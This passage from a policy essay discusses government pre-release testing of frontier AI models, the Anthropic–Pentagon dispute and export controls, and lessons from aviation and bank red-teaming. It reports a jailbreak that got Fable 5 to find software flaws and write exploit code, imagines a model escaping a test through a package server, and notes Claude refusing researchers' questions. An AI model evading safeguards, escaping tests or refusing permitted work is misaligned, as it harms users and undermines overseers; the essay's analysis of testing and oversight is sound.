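Here q is the chance that a third party punishes the developer for sharing, and S is the size of the penalty. Suppose the developer trusts the evaluator completely, so p is zero, and would gain 5 from sharing. A 20% chance of a penalty of 50 is still enough to stop it, because the expected penalty is 10. No report cites a law behind the White House's request. But three months earlier the same government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so either company could imagine how large S might be.

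Access since October is only partly public. Narayan named one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The results UK AISI published on 1 December are better evidence, because they covered a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. Anthropic's position is less clear. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the October announcement did not specify every model under test, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Parallel Parliament records that in January the government declined to say whether the institute had early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, because it does not give "a running commentary". Silence about Mythos 5.1 therefore proves little about access to it. This discretion reassures developers,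 but it also makes it hard for anyone else to notice when access stops.

Asked how long the result would last, Narayan replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Some British politicians wanted stricter regulation of American developers instead. A British law could make it harder for developers to refuse UK AISI, but it would leave them under conflicting pressure from the British and US governments, and the US government could do them more harm.

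### Anthropic's two relationships with Washington

Anthropic's dealings with its own government are a harder test of trust, because the company fought one part of the government in court while giving another part its unreleased models.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations.

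The courts split over the two designations. On 27 August a federal court in California rejected the one made under a law that covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, so the majority did not require hostile intent. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

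The appeals court relied in part on findings that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Nothing suggests that CAISI supplied any of this. But evaluators routinely record which requests a model refuses, so a lawyer for a developer that lets officials test its models could reasonably ask for a written promise that such records won't be used in contract disputes.

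The second conflict concerned the safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was meant for the public. On 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

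Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. It adds that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That testing did not protect the company from a report by another party, Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

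Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, and CAISI could probably have established this in a day or two. In the officials' defence, they had a report of a broken safeguard on an exceptionally capable hacking model, and every day of checking would have left the model open to foreign users. But they could have asked Anthropic to switch off the disputed function while CAISI checked.

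The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI had been told that month to stop publishing its assessments, so the only public account of its findings is the company's.

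Throughout this, Anthropic's renegotiated agreement with CAISI continued. After the suspension, the company also offered earlier access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the evaluators, computing power for government tests, and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

Growing trust is only part of the explanation, because a developer also shares when refusing becomes too risky. Anthropic had just learned that the government could take its best product off the market in an afternoon. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, so Anthropic could not easily treat the evaluators as separate from the officials who had punished it. But CAISI's technical work gave both sides a way to end the dispute, which is a good reason for a company to want competent evaluators even when it distrusts the officials they report to.

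OpenAI drew a similar lesson about unpredictability. After the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, OpenAI replied that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Developers and governments would reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in advance which findings justify which response. A developer would have less reason to fear what evaluators might find if it knew that a minor flaw would lead to a repair request and not a recall. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first of these. Governments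 should help set such a scale because developers have an interest in low scores.

### What aviation learned about reporting

Aviation companies and officials have had much longer to work out when they can trust each other. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

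The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report near misses. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA knows aviation and has no power to punish pilots. Its staff remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

The FAA's own rules also bar it from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The programme's record closely matches the table of expectations, since pilots could see for decades that NASA kept their identities secret and that nobody used the reports against them.

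Keeping the people who receive reports of safety problems separate from those who punish would also work well in AI. Like NASA, which collects aviation safety reports, UK AISI has no power to punish. CAISI has none either, but it shares a department with officials who can punish, and closer ties to the White House weaken the separation. Congress could bar officials from penalising a developer based on its voluntary report, except in cases of deliberate concealment or serious harm.

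Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. If a public report described an unreleased model that had broken out of a test through a package server, specialists would quickly guess whose it was. Evaluators would have to protect developers by delaying reports and leaving out details. Protection from penalties would also give developers less reason to report. Pilots report partly because the FAA could otherwise punish them, while American AI developers have few legal duties they could be punished for breaching.

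### What went wrong at Boeing

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so for decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to approve some designs on its behalf. Aviation became far safer over that period, which is a fair argument for delegation, but delegation can also fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Boeing had added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing gave the software more power and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA officials who set pilot training still believed it worked only in rare high-speed conditions, and let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with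 prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA officials.

Boeing changed the design after describing it to the FAA group, so the group had not assessed the actual product. Boeing still paid the employees who approved work for the FAA, and in a 2016 internal survey, about four in ten respondents reported possible undue pressure. The FAA also had too few people who understood the whole system to notice what was missing.

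The FAA's loss of trust in Boeing lasted for years. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it began to return part of that work only in September 2025. The recovery had been set back in 2024, when a door panel blew out of another MAX. Under the new arrangement, Boeing and the FAA issue certificates in alternate weeks, so inspectors can compare the two. This offers a practical way out of the trap in the decision rule, because Boeing can build a new record without regaining full control at once.

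An AI developer that runs a dangerous-capability test itself and sends a government the score is doing the same kind of delegated work. This is tempting for CAISI because its budget is small. Governments should keep enough skilled staff to repeat some of the tests without warning, and should require developers to report every change to a model or its safeguards after a test. Reporting every change is harder in AI than in aviation because an aircraft's approved design changes slowly, whereas a developer may adjust a model or a filter every week. Governments and developers would need to agree which changes are large enough to require another test.

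The FAA could also ground the Boeing 737 MAX. An AI evaluator without a similar power can end the cooperation or tell ministers if it discovers a deception, but it cannot protect the public on its own authority.

### The Bank of England's tests

CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014, is closer to red-teaming AI models. It tests whether important banks and other financial firms can withstand a skilled cyberattack. Specialists first study who might attack a firm and how. Accredited testers then use those attackers' methods on the firm's live systems. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the exercise, so the testers also learn whether the ordinary security staff notice them. The control group can stop the test if it threatens real services.

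The bank hires and pays the testers, which would normally create a conflict of interest. But it can choose only accredited companies that have shown their competence, and the regulators help set the scope and see the results. Afterwards the bank agrees a repair plan with its supervisors, who follow it up. The regulators publish the common weaknesses from recent tests without naming the banks, so others can learn from them.

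UK AISI and CAISI could copy much of this. A repair plan with dates would fill the biggest gap in the published AI agreements, which do not require a developer to fix anything. To test how a developer's monitoring team reacts to misuse, evaluators could attack a product from ordinary accounts and measure how long the company took to notice. Only a control group of a few senior people at the developer would know about the test, and they could stop it if necessary. Summaries of common weaknesses would work better than anonymous reports on single models, though even a summary would cover so few companies that readers might identify them.

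Banks, however, cannot withdraw from oversight by the Bank of England. They need permission to operate in Britain, and their regulators have legal powers to demand information and repairs. CBEST's cooperative approach depends on those powers, even if the regulators rarely have to mention them. A bank can also usually fix the weakness a tester exploited, whereas an AI developer whose model has learned how to break into networks can restrict who uses that ability but may be unable to remove it. The developer and the government can therefore disagree about whether a repair is complete.

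### When a second government is involved

Banking also has a partial answer to the problem Britain faced in September 2026. A large bank operates in many countries, and each regulator could demand its own test attack on the same systems. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework similar to CBEST. It allows authorities in several countries to oversee a test jointly or accept one led by another authority. Since January 2025 EU law has required important financial firms to undergo such tests.

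Britain and the United States could make a similar arrangement for AI. They could agree that both institutes start on the same day, or that American agencies go first for a fixed number of days, after which the developer could share the model with Britain without asking again. Either version would remove most of the uncertainty that stopped developers in September. A president could still abandon the agreement, but would have to do so openly, whereas the public learned of the September request from unnamed officials.

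The 737 MAX shows the risk of having one country test while the others accept its verdict. For years foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval of American aircraft. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. It could do that because it had engineers who understood the aircraft and the legal power to ban it from European airspace. UK AISI has the technical staff but lacks comparable legal power, and it would lose the staff too if it went long enough without access to AI models.
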